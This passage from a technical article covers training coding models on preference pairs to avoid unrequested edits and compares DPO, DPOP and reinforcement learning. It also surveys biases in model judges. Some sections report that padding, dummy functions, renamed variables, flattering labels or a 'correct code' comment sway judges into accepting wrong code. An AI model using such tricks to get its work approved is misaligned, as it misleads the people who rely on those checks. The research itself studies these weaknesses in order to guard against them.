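A team can make padded pairs by pruning a working patch. The pruned version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In the `parse_date` example, pruning leaves only the fix, so the two answers differ only in the three unneeded edits.

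Goel and colleagues tested pruning on agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Their program reverts one code block and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, it leaves the block out and tries the next one on the smaller patch, but it never removes all of the code. When two checks each prevent the same crash, the program removes whichever it tries first and keeps the other, because the test fails once both are gone.

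They used only tests that an agent could see while working, because the benchmark's hidden tests would not exist for a new bug. They also tried a self-audit. They showed each patch to the model that had written it, or to a closely related model, asked it to justify every block, and dropped the blocks it couldn't justify.

| Method | Code blocks removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still resolve the issue |
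|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 997 of 5,060 | 40% | 67% | 87% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the repository's tests | 863 of 5,060 | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| Self-audit | 1,238 of 13,729 | 66% | 36% | 98% |

Precision here is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed. Both measures use the stronger check based on the developer's patch. The self-audit covered 6,345 patches, but test-based pruning covered only 2,495, mainly because many agents had never run a test command that the program could reuse.

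For training data, precision matters more than recall, because an unneeded block that pruning misses stays in both patches and does not separate them, while removing a needed block means the pair labels a damaged patch as chosen. More than half of the blocks that test-based pruning removed were needed under the stronger check. The 89% figure also overstates how reliable pruning is, because it includes patches that pruning left unchanged. About 272 of the 2,495 patches stopped resolving their issue. Pruning with both sets of tests removed 863 blocks, so it changed at most 863 patches and broke at least 31% of the ones it changed.

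A team preparing data can prune patches better than an agent at work because it can run the benchmark's full tests on each pruned patch and discard the failures. Needed blocks that no test exercises are harder to catch. For those, a team could combine the two methods, removing a block only when the tests pass without it and the model can't justify it. Goel and colleagues report the methods separately, so the precision of the combination is unknown, but the yield would certainly be lower. A person should still compare a sample of the removed blocks with the request.

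An earlier version of the agent's own patch is a poor shortcut for building these pairs. When Goel and colleagues went back to when an agent's tests first passed, the number of code blocks across 3,031 patches fell only from 7,419 to 7,269. Most of the unneeded code was already there, so the earlier and later versions rarely differ in the way a padded pair requires.

A team can also start from a known minimal fix and add unneeded edits. This makes the labels more reliable because the team knows which edits it added. The edits must still resemble the ones models make. If every rejected patch contains a type check, the model may learn only to avoid type checks. The categories from Zhu and colleagues can help the team vary the edits. Needless checks and rewrites were the most common, but 23.6% of the high-distance repairs added features. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a sample count and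 an index in a plotting function, but it also added an analytic curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid.

Goel and colleagues recommend pruning training data in this way before supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They measured how well pruning works but didn't train a model on the pruned data. Zhu and colleagues trained on pairs but sampled the two sides separately, as Luo and colleagues did for RECAP. None of these experiments shows how much more a model gains from padded pairs than from ordinary ones. The argument for padded pairs is that they remove other explanations for the label.

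### Controlling for correctness and form

Both patches in a pair must pass the same tests. If the rejected patches often fail, the model can fit the labels by learning which patches work, and it will learn little about scope. A team should also train for correctness, but with a separate group of pairs so that it can check what each group contributes. It should run the tests more than once, because some suites give different results on the same code. Goel and colleagues excluded 450 patches because, even before any pruning, their tests failed or didn't pass consistently.

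The two patches should also match in form. A ranking by edit distance usually ignores comments and layout, as Zhu and colleagues' does, but DPO trains on the full text of each answer. If the chosen answers have fewer comments or shorter explanations, the model learns to produce those too. Both answers should use the same output format, either two diffs or two complete functions, with any explanation removed.

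Running an automatic formatter on the finished patches can add unrequested changes to the chosen patch, because the formatter will change lines throughout any original file that doesn't follow its style. The team should instead format the original program before sampling any repairs. Reformatting is itself a common unrequested change, so the team should also deliberately create a few pairs that differ only in formatting.

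Some patches are badly written as diffs, whatever they change. The Microsoft teams built a useful filter for this problem. Their model writes each patch as a file path and line number, followed by the lines to delete and then the lines to add. They defined seventeen rules for a valid patch and divided violations into two classes:

- Thirteen violations are critical. The patch cannot be applied correctly, or it leaves a visible defect. Examples are naming a file that isn't in the prompt, deleting a line that doesn't match the file, and adding lines that duplicate the code next to them.
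- Four are suboptimal. The patch works but is wasteful in form, as when it deletes an unchanged line and adds it back, or when it includes an edit with no effect beside real edits.

This patch for `window_means` has a suboptimal violation:

```diff
-    means = []
-    for i in range(len(values) - size):
+    means = []
+    for i in range(len(values) - size + 1):
```

This patch produces the same program as the one-line fix. A team that counted changed lines might reject it in favor of the one-line version, and a model trained on that pair would learn about diff notation but nothing about scope.

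A team should discard candidates with critical violations before ranking, because using them as rejected answers would mostly teach the model to avoid malformed diffs. Suboptimal candidates are worth rewriting and keeping. The Microsoft teams had a language model rewrite every training example that broke any rule until the example satisfied all seventeen rules and still made the intended edit. They were more lenient in reinforcement learning, because penalizing suboptimal patches as well as critical ones risked making the model worse. For preference pairs, a simpler method is to apply both patches and generate new diffs from the resulting files with the same tool.

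The seventeen rules don't cover scope. The needless type check in candidate 4 would satisfy all of them if the model wrote it in the required format, so the filter can only supplement the ranking.

### Pairs in which the wider patch wins

If the smaller patch wins every pair, two lessons fit the labels equally well. The intended lesson is to make no unneeded edits, and the simpler one is to change as little as possible.

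Suppose a reward model has learned only to subtract 0.05 points for each changed line. GPT-5.4 repaired the off-by-one bug with 65 changed lines, while the minimal fix has two, one deleted and one inserted. The score difference is 63 × 0.05 = 3.15, so the formula for reward models gives the minimal fix a 96% probability of winning. This prediction is correct, and so are similar ones throughout the dataset.

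The same reward model prefers the wrong patch for the earlier request to add a required argument. The complete patch replaces 13 lines, one in the function and one in each of the twelve files that call it. Each replacement counts as a deletion and an addition, so the patch has 26 changed lines. The incomplete patch edits only the function and has 2. It therefore scores 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 points higher, and the reward model gives it a 77% probability of winning. Reinforcement learning on such scores would train the coding model to leave work undone.

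Zhu and colleagues report a result consistent with this danger. When they trained and tested with exactly one fault per program, DPO reduced excess edit distance from 0.089 to 0.013, but the share of problems solved fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. The model may have learned to edit too little, although they did not test that explanation and DPO can reduce correctness for other reasons.

The Microsoft teams saw a clearer case of a model's behavior reflecting a gap in its training data. Their existing examples contained few requests that needed several edits, and the first models mostly stopped after one edit. Adding single-line completions didn't help, but increasing the share of multi-edit examples did. They trained these models by imitation, so the result doesn't transfer directly to preference pairs, but it shows that a model can learn the usual size of an answer along with its content.

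A team therefore needs counterexample pairs, in which the wider patch wins because the request requires it. The cleanest way to make one is to keep the same two patches and change the request. Candidate 1 beats candidate 4 when the request is "The last window is missing from the output. Please fix," but candidate 4 wins when it is "The last window is missing from the output. Please fix it, and raise an error if `values` is not a list." Both patches still pass the original tests. A model that judges only by patch size gets exactly one of the two pairs right, so a model must use the request to fit both labels. Requests rewritten this way tend to state the extra work more explicitly than developers do, so a team shouldn't rely on them alone.

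Developers' patches can supply less obvious cases. In the probes by Goel and colleagues, removing a block that the tests didn't need from a developer's patch usually still changed the program's behavior. This leaves a narrower patch that passes the tests but lacks something the developer put in. The full patch should win if the request called for that behavior, so a labeler has to check the request each time.

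Planted bugs can work the same way. In Zhu and colleagues' 400-problem benchmark, 129 of the 568 faults add, change or remove guards for edge cases. When the planted fault is a missing guard, the correct patch adds a check. A team can leave that edge case out of the tests, mention it in the request, and reject a patch that repairs everything else but omits the guard. Such pairs also keep the model from learning that every new check is a mistake.

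Counterexamples should include ordinary bug reports as well as refactorings and new features. Otherwise the model may learn to write wide patches for features and tiny ones for all bugs, and it will fail on a bug that needs edits in four files.

A team has to find out by experiment how many counterexamples to include. The Microsoft teams faced a similar choice about examples in which the best suggestion is no edit. After trying several proportions, they made these 45% of the 17,454 supervised fine-tuning examples, then 21% of the reinforcement learning examples. Those shares suit an editor that must often suggest nothing, so there is no reason to copy them for patches. A team can train small models on a few mixes, test each on requests that need one line and requests that need many, and choose the mix that reduces unneeded edits without leaving more of the larger requests unfinished.

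## What training on the pairs changes

DPO is the simplest way to train on finished pairs, but it can reduce its loss while making the narrow fix less likely. Padded pairs increase this risk because their two patches are so similar.

### How DPO treats two similar patches

As before, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and its frozen starting copy give to a patch. For each pair, let

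Δc = log π(chosen) − log π₀(chosen)

Δr = log π(rejected) − log π₀(rejected)

loss = −log σ( β · (Δc − Δr) )

A positive Δc means training has made the chosen patch more likely, and a negative Δr means it has made the rejected patch less likely. Both start at 0, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, however long its patches are. Each update pushes log π(chosen) up and log π(rejected) down with the same weight, β · σ(−β(Δc − Δr)). With β = 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the weight is 0.05 at the start and falls to 0.012 once the gap between Δc and Δr reaches 20. Pairs the model already separates well therefore have little further effect.

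A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a patch is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. If both patches open with the same tokens, those terms are identical and cancel out.

In the padded pair for `window_means`, both answers could be complete functions that begin with the same `def` line. The chosen patch continues with `means`, while the rejected one continues with `if`, the start of its type check. Training makes `means` more likely after the `def` line and `if` less likely, which is what the team wants.

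After the type check, the rejected patch contains the same tokens as the chosen one, including the `+ 1` that fixes the bug. Their terms in the loss don't cancel exactly because different code precedes them. Training pushes the probability of `+ 1` up in a function without the check and down in a function with it. The two contexts are so similar that these updates largely undo each other, and a small imbalance can leave the correct fix less likely in both.

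The loss can also fall without reducing over-editing. The model might become less likely to write `isinstance` after `if not` but remain just as likely to write `if`. It would then produce this rejected patch less often but still add other kinds of input checks. Varying the unneeded edits across pairs makes this less likely.

### When the chosen patch becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between Δc and Δr, so it can fall while both patches lose probability. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen patch drops from −4 to −6 and that of the rejected patch from −12 to −34. Then Δc is −2, Δr is −22, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, but the model writes the chosen patch 0.25% of the time instead of 1.8%. The lost probability goes to patches outside the pair, which don't appear in the loss. Some of those may be good fixes, but others may leave the bug in place.

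This matters for narrow patches in particular. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites an observation that DPO may reduce accuracy when the two answers in a pair differ by only a few edits. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a term to prevent this. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used DPOP to train AdaPatcher. In the notation above, their loss is

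loss = −log σ( β · (Δc − Δr) − λ · max(0, −Δc) )

The added term is 0 as long as the chosen patch is at least as likely as it was before training. If the patch becomes less likely, the term grows in proportion to the drop, at a rate set by λ. The table shows the effect with β = 0.1 and, for illustration, λ = 1.

| State of training | Δc | Δr | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
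| Both patches become less likely | −2 | −22 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| Only the rejected patch becomes less likely | 0 | −20 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

DPO gives the last two rows the same loss, while DPOP gives no credit for the middle row. With these values, each one-unit drop in the chosen patch cancels the benefit of an 11-unit drop in the rejected patch.

DPOP's added term depends only on the total log-probability of the whole chosen patch, so it could remain 0 while the model becomes more certain about the tokens it copies and less certain about `+ 1`. Teams should record Δc and Δr separately during training whichever loss they use, because the loss alone doesn't show whether the chosen patches are losing probability.

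### Short chosen patches and long rejected ones

A patch's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its length affects how DPO can reduce the loss. The sum can't exceed 0, so a chosen patch that starts at −4 can gain at most 4. With β = 0.1, that gain alone would reduce the loss only to 0.513. Targeted patches written as complete functions often start near 0 because most of their tokens copy existing code. Any further reduction in loss has to come from the rejected patch, whose log-probability can fall without limit.

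The model can make a long rejected patch much less likely by lowering each token's probability only slightly. To lower a patch's log-probability by 20, the model has to cut each token's probability by an average of 25% if the patch has 70 tokens, but by only 3% if it has 600. The loss is the same in both cases, so a pair with a very large rewrite can reach a low loss through small changes spread across its tokens, which barely affect how often the model starts a rewrite. Long rejected patches also contribute far more token terms to the early updates than the short patches preferred over them, so a few long ones can dominate a batch.

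The output format also affects what the model learns. If a patch adds 60 unneeded tokens to an 800-token function, the two complete functions differ in length by less than 8%. As diffs that list only the changed lines, the same two patches might have 30 and 90 tokens, and the model could fit the labels mostly by learning to write short answers.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* also describes a variant of DPO that penalizes the length difference between the winning and losing answers. This could limit the influence of very long rejected patches, but it can't distinguish needed code from unneeded code. Pairs in which the wider patch wins address that distinction more directly.

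### How DPO compared with other training methods

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B to make small repairs. All four used the 4,141 faulty programs described in the previous section:

- Plain fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the reference repair.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning trained it to imitate the three passing candidates closest to the reference, out of eight that the model wrote.
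- DPO used the closest and farthest passing candidates as a pair.
- Reinforcement learning sampled 16 new repairs per program. A passing repair earned 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, and a failing one earned −0.2.

They tested each model on 400 programs with the kinds of fault it had trained on, then on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `any` with `all` or dropping a filter from a list comprehension. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which the untrained model scored 32.6%. The last column gives the change from that score in points.

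| Method | Solved, seen faults | Excess, seen faults | Solved, unseen faults | Excess, unseen faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% (−14.9) |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% (−6.9) |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% (−4.6) |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% (+0.6) |

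Plain fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo the faults in its training set. The model's tiny amount of excess editing on unseen faults is misleading because it was measured only on the 183 programs that the model still repaired. In 21.3% of those repairs, the model changed fewer tokens than the reference fix did.

The other three methods solved almost the same share of programs with unseen faults. With 400 programs, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the differences are within sampling error. The methods differ much more in patch size. DPO's excess more than quadrupled from seen to unseen faults, while reinforcement learning's barely changed. How well DPO kept patches small apparently depended partly on the kind of fault. A team that tests a DPO-trained model only on the kinds of bug in its pairs would probably overestimate how narrow its patches will be on other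 kinds.

### Comparison with the untrained model

The main comparison doesn't include the untrained model's repair scores, so it can't show directly how much DPO narrowed the patches. Zhu and colleagues do give those scores for the one-fault experiment mentioned in the previous section, which covered all four methods:

| Method, one fault per program | Solved | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.5% | 0.089 |
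| Plain fine-tuning | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

DPO's excess in the main comparison (0.092) isn't comparable to the untrained model's excess here (0.089), because the programs in the main test have one or two faults. The similar scores therefore don't mean that DPO had no effect.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the missing baseline. They repeated reinforcement learning with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on their rank. At rank 1, the smallest, the model solved 73.8% of the programs with unseen faults, with an excess of 0.166. Excess fell steadily during their full-weight reinforcement learning runs, so the untrained model probably started above 0.166. If so, DPO cut the excess by more than 40% in the main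 comparison.

DPO's drop in correctness in the one-fault experiment may come from editing too little, as the previous section noted, or from chosen patches losing probability during training. Records of Δc would help tell these explanations apart, but Zhu and colleagues don't report them.

### Results for DPOP and AdaPatcher

When Zhu and colleagues trained all the model's weights with DPOP, the model solved 71.8% of the programs with unseen faults, compared with 78.7% for DPO, though its excess was lower, at 0.064. The lower solve rate suggests that the falling probability of the chosen patches was not the main problem, since DPOP should have done better than DPO if it were. With LoRA at rank 64, DPOP solved 78.3% with an excess of 0.082, while reinforcement learning with the same kind of adapter solved 79.7% with an excess of 0.051.

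These results don't show that the added term is harmful. Zhu and colleagues report one score for each setup, and the two DPOP runs differ by almost as much as full-weight DPOP and DPO do. They also give no LoRA result for DPO, so the two losses can't be compared directly in that setting. But the results give no reason to expect DPOP alone to prevent a loss of correctness.

AdaPatcher's own results, from early 2025, also suggest a small effect. Dai and colleagues built the system on CodeLlama-7B, now an old model, and tested it on 1,668 faulty Python programs. They measured accuracy (the share of programs that pass every test after repair) and consistency (the share of lines the repair preserves).

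| Version | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama with instructions only | 10.67% | 54.96% |
| CodeLlama with ordinary fine-tuning | 28.12% | 51.16% |
| AdaPatcher without preference learning | 32.07% | 56.78% |
| Complete AdaPatcher | 31.95% | 57.18% |

Preference learning raised consistency by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, or about two programs. Most of AdaPatcher's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from showing the model where the bug probably was. When Dai and colleagues removed the training stage that taught the model to use those locations, consistency fell to 54.39% and accuracy to 28.05%.

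The pairs may have limited what preference learning could achieve. Dai and colleagues describe the rejected patches as both incorrect and larger, so the labels would not separate a preference for correct patches from a preference for smaller ones. Luo and colleagues, who reused 1,227 pairs from the dataset, describe both patches in each pair as correct. If Luo and colleagues are right, the labels do not mix correctness with size, and they are a less likely explanation for the small effect.

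AdaPatcher also did poorly on SWE-bench Verified. Luo and colleagues gave it the issue and the code context from each of four repair systems, and it resolved 50 to 89 fewer issues than the original systems. This was a hard test for a method designed for single programs.

Yang and colleagues compared AdaPatcher with PAFT, their fine-tuning method, on Defects4J. PAFT uses no preference pairs. It aligns the buggy and fixed code and gives extra weight in the training loss to tokens that the fix keeps. With the same base model, PAFT's first attempt passed the tests on 10.1% of bugs, compared with 5.9% for AdaPatcher, and its median edit distance was 42, compared with 61. PAFT also orders its examples from small edits to large ones and trains on the prompt as well as the answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token weights. The results do show that imitation can do better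 than plain fine-tuning did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

### Loss of general coding ability

A model that makes narrower repairs but writes worse code elsewhere may not be worth deploying. Qwen3-4B lost almost half of its LiveCodeBench score after plain fine-tuning and about a seventh after DPO. DPO's drop of 4.6 points is probably more than noise, because it is about twice as large as the changes that seem to occur without a clear pattern. In the LoRA experiments with reinforcement learning, the score fell by 2.2 points at ranks 1 and 8 but rose by 0.1 at rank 64.

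The cause is less certain. Zhu and colleagues say the result is consistent with earlier findings that supervised training can overfit narrow synthetic data, while reinforcement learning preserves more general skills. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, also differed. It was 10⁻⁵ for plain fine-tuning, rejection-sampled fine-tuning and DPO, and 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning. This tenfold difference doesn't make the comparison invalid, because the same rate can have different effects under different losses, but it leaves open whether DPO with smaller updates would have preserved more of the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues say they didn't have the computing resources for a full search over such settings.

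A team can test this by training at several learning rates and running a general coding benchmark on each resulting model. It should choose a model based on correct repairs, excess edits and general coding together, since the settings that produce the smallest patches may also do the most damage.

### Why DPO may have edited more than reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the training objective, after ruling out the number of candidates. With eight repairs per program instead of 16, to match DPO, reinforcement learning still solved 76.3% of programs with unseen faults, and its excess was only 0.030. But the two methods differ in several other ways, any of which could contribute to the gap.

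One difference is that the DPO candidates all came from the untrained model, while reinforcement learning sampled new repairs as the model changed. Once a DPO-trained model stops making large rewrites, it may start making smaller unneeded edits that its pairs seldom contain.

Choosing extreme pairs may make this worse. If a program has five passing candidates, DPO trains on only the closest and the farthest. A repair that only renames a variable will rarely be the rejected answer, because another candidate usually changes more. The model therefore gets little evidence against renaming a variable, though it gets plenty against rewriting a function. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores every repair.

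*DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure, the "distance-calibrated reward margin", that helps compare ways of pairing. It is high when the two answers differ greatly in the qualities that training should teach and little in other ways. It measures the overall difference by token edit distance and by the gap between the log-probabilities the starting model gives the two answers. An extreme pair has a large margin, but if the rejected patch also uses a different method to solve the problem, much of the distance is unrelated to unneeded edits. A padded pair scores higher because its answers differ only in the unneeded edits. But training on padded pairs with DPO may reduce accuracy, because the two answers share so many tokens. A team that uses them should therefore try DPOP as well as DPO, despite DPOP's weak results on extreme pairs.

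Both patches in every DPO pair passed the tests, so the DPO data did nothing to discourage failing repairs. Reinforcement learning penalized failing repairs directly, which may explain why it maintained correctness in the one-fault experiment while DPO didn't.

But reinforcement learning doesn't produce small patches by itself. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, excess on unseen faults was 0.189, almost four times as high as with the full reward. Ke and colleagues found the same problem on Python and Verilog, a hardware description language. As training with a correctness-only reward continued, models solved more problems but rewrote more of each program.

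Changing one part of the DPO setup at a time could separate these explanations. A team could sample new candidates from the partly trained model and run DPO again, pair the closest candidate with every other passing one, or add pairs in which the rejected patch fails the tests. Until someone runs these experiments, the comparison supports only the conclusion that DPO on extreme pairs generalized less well than reinforcement learning with an edit penalty for one 4-billion-parameter model repairing planted faults in short Python programs. It doesn't show how DPO would do with better pairs or on real bugs, since Zhu and colleagues tested only their reinforcement learning models on Defects4J.

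### Preference training on whole repositories

Luo and colleagues introduced RECAP, a patch refiner that applies DPO to patches for whole repositories, in August 2026. They built it on Qwen3.5-27B and took its preference data from 411 concise developer patches. They made two larger versions of each patch and had the imitation-trained refiner make ten attempts to shorten each version. Attempts that were still larger than the developer's patch became the rejected answers, giving 822 pairs.

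The table gives averages over the four repair systems, including the surplus in changed lines over the developers' patches.

| Version | Issues resolved, of 500 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 325 | 242% |
| Refiner without training | 293 | 37% |
| After imitation | 276 | 15% |
| After imitation and DPO | 332 | 4% |

Unlike DPO in the one-fault experiment, preference training here increased correctness while reducing patch size. Luo and colleagues explain that imitation had trained the refiner to cut too much, and that DPO restrained it by contrasting developer patches with "over-aggressive samples." But the rejected patches were still larger than the developers', so they aren't obvious examples of cutting too much. Another possible explanation is that many of them didn't work. Luo and colleagues selected them by size and don't describe running tests on them. If they failed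 more often than the developers' patches, DPO trained the refiner to favor correctness as well as concision.

The average rose because the refiner fixed more patches than it broke. Across the four systems, it fixed 121 failing patches but broke 93 of the 1,300 working ones, or about 7%. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the refiner, the average fell slightly, from the original 325 resolved issues to 321. With a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, it stayed roughly the same. The reduction in patch size carried over to these smaller models better than the gain in correctness did.

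RECAP's task is also easier than an agent's. The refiner starts with a candidate patch and the relevant code, and it writes its answer in one pass. An agent has to find the code, make edits over many steps and react to test results. The choice that leads to an unneeded edit may come long before the edit. DPO on finished patches doesn't label those earlier steps, so RECAP's results don't show that the same pairs would make an agent's first draft narrower.

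## How model judges respond to length and added code

Zhu and colleagues could label their training pairs by edit distance because they had planted the bugs. For real bugs without a known smallest fix, a team may instead use a model judge to choose the better of two working patches. If the judge tends to favor larger patches, a model trained on its labels will learn to over-edit.

People who worry that model judges prefer larger diffs, even when the fix is the same, often cite length bias, but that term covers several different findings. Some judges, though not all, clearly prefer longer text. In one experiment, a judge accepted more programs, including wrong ones, after researchers padded them with useless code. The preference for larger diffs is only inferred from such results, and some evidence points the other way.

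### Longer text

Researchers noticed verbosity bias soon after they began using models as judges. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes an early study of chat assistants in which judges favored longer responses, the response shown first, and their own responses. Reward models showed a similar tendency. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that Singhal and colleagues traced much of the improvement in reward during training on human feedback to longer responses, and attributed this to the reward models. Kadam adds that this work didn't study code quality directly.

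Length and quality often go together, so a judge that picks longer answers may simply be picking better ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two with 50 pairs of text answers. One answer in each pair was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The verbosity score is

b = P(judge picks the longer answer) − P(judge picks the shorter answer)

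For example, a judge that picks the longer answer 30 times, the shorter one 8 times and a tie 12 times scores (30 − 8)/50 = 0.44. The five judges differed in direction as well as strength:

| Judge | Verbosity score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be due to chance. Claude's preference for shorter answers is much less certain, because its score of −0.12 would have a standard error of about 0.14 with 50 pairs and no ties. Ties would reduce the standard error. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, so another writer's filler might have a different effect.

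On 25 other pairs, Soumik compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the five judges correctly chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. So Llama and the two Gemini models can recognize completeness, but they also reward elaboration that adds nothing.

A length-bias score near zero wouldn't be enough for labeling patches. Soumik counts a tie as the right verdict on padded text, but under the standard for targeted patches, the version without unneeded edits should win. A judge that rated every padded pair a tie would have no length bias but would produce no usable labels.

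*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that an ordinary correlation between length and score can easily be mistaken for length bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against a rubric, which included the official answer where the exam board had published one. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, and every judge's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74.

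The advantage of longer answers disappeared in comparisons between writers. Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their mean scores were 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 depending on reasoning effort, while the length of its answers barely changed. Lin concludes that longer answers to a given question scored higher because they covered more of the rubric's criteria.

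This is good evidence against a large length premium in that setting, but it can't rule out a small one. Only two model families wrote the answers, so if Sonnet's were slightly worse and the judges gave a little credit for length, the averages could still come out equal. Lin also tested for a length premium only with the rubric in place, so the result doesn't apply to a judge that is only asked to pick the better patch.

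### Explanations and labels around the code

A model often returns an explanation with its patch, and a judge may respond to the explanation instead of the code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 13 judges with those of developers who had picked between two answers in real use. They had a language model mark which answer in each pair did better on qualities such as clarity or error handling. They then fitted separate statistical models to the developers' choices and to each judge's, to compare how much weight developers and judges gave each quality. On 500 coding questions from a chat site, judges favored longer explanations of the code, while developers favored shorter ones.

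Formatting can have a larger effect than length. When Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, four of the five strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on a scale like the one for verbosity. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. A team comparing patches can avoid both length and formatting effects by removing the explanations and showing the two patches in the same format.

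Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how labeling answers as detailed or concise affects model judges. They used CodeJudgeBench, a set of 5,352 pairs that each contain one correct and one wrong answer, and asked three judges to pick the correct one. In the verbosity condition, they added a note to the judge's prompt describing the first answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as "concise, to-the-point," regardless of their actual length. They left the code unchanged.

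Zhao and colleagues ran each pair in both orders for the two smaller judges and in one order for a GPT model. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct program on the repair tasks, without the note and then with it.

| Judge | Correct program labeled "extended" | Correct program labeled "concise" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% → 69.2% | 79.8% → 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 67.4% → 51.2% | 49.3% → 61.7% |
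| GPT | 82.9% → 77.7% | – |

All three judges picked the program less often when the note called it extended. Averaged over both orders, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's rate of choosing the first answer fell from 59% to 45% on repair tasks and from 58% to 29% on code generation. This is the opposite of a preference for length, so the study is not evidence that judges favor longer code. The contrast may also come from the second label, "to-the-point", which sounds like praise.

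The result shows that a short description can change a verdict on identical code. When another note described the first answer as having "a confident, constructive tone" and the second as having a hesitant one, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first about 90% of the time on repair tasks. These two Qwen models are small, and the general-purpose one often failed to give a verdict in the required format, but the GPT model also shifted by several points on most notes. A team should therefore hide commit messages and the coding model's summaries of its own patch from the judge.

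### Programs with more code in them

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges change their verdicts when code is edited in ways that don't affect what it does. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner problems from the contest site AtCoder, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They removed all comments and asked six judges whether each program was correct, giving them only the task and the code. They then made the edits and asked again.

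One change was to insert a dummy function that the program never calls, taken from a correct solution to another problem. If the extra code makes a judge more lenient, the judge will accept more correct programs and more incorrect ones.

Adding a single dummy function changed accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but the direction depended on the judge and the language. On Python, GPT-4o became stricter, accepting 77.7% of the correct programs, down from 84.7%, and 32.8% of the incorrect ones, down from 36.9%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient. Moon and colleagues suggest that the extra length may help a program while a function with no purpose raises doubts about it, so the two effects partly cancel out.

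Larger amounts of dummy code had a clearer effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only judge they tested this way:

| Dummy functions | Length, compared with the original | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

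The lengths are for the correct programs. With eight functions, the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect programs. The figures for correct programs matter more for preference pairs in which both patches pass the tests. If a team used this judge to filter such patches for correctness, it would keep 89% of the heavily padded ones and 80% of the clean ones, so padded patches would be over-represented before any pairs were compared.

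Renaming variables also made judges more lenient. When Moon and colleagues replaced the names with 24 random letters, the judges leaned toward "correct" in 80% of the combinations of judge, language and type of program. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, the effect began at two letters and grew with the length of the names. Extra functionality can't explain this leniency, because the renamed programs have more characters but no additional statements. Length can't be the whole explanation either, because two-letter names are short. Without meaningful names, the code may have looked more sophisticated or harder to fault.

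A comment can have a similar effect with almost no added length. When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to the top of each Python program, GPT-4o accepted 49.0% of the incorrect programs, up from 36.9%. A wide rewrite has more room for reassuring comments, so a team could remove comments before asking the judge about correctness and restore them before asking about unrequested changes.

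The dummy functions in these experiments differ considerably from over-editing. The type check in `window_means` runs on every call and looks relevant to the task, so a judge has less reason to find it odd than a stray function from another problem. It may get more credit per line, but nobody has measured that. The judges also assessed whole programs one at a time, and only for correctness, so they never chose which of two patches they would rather merge. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

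### Larger diffs

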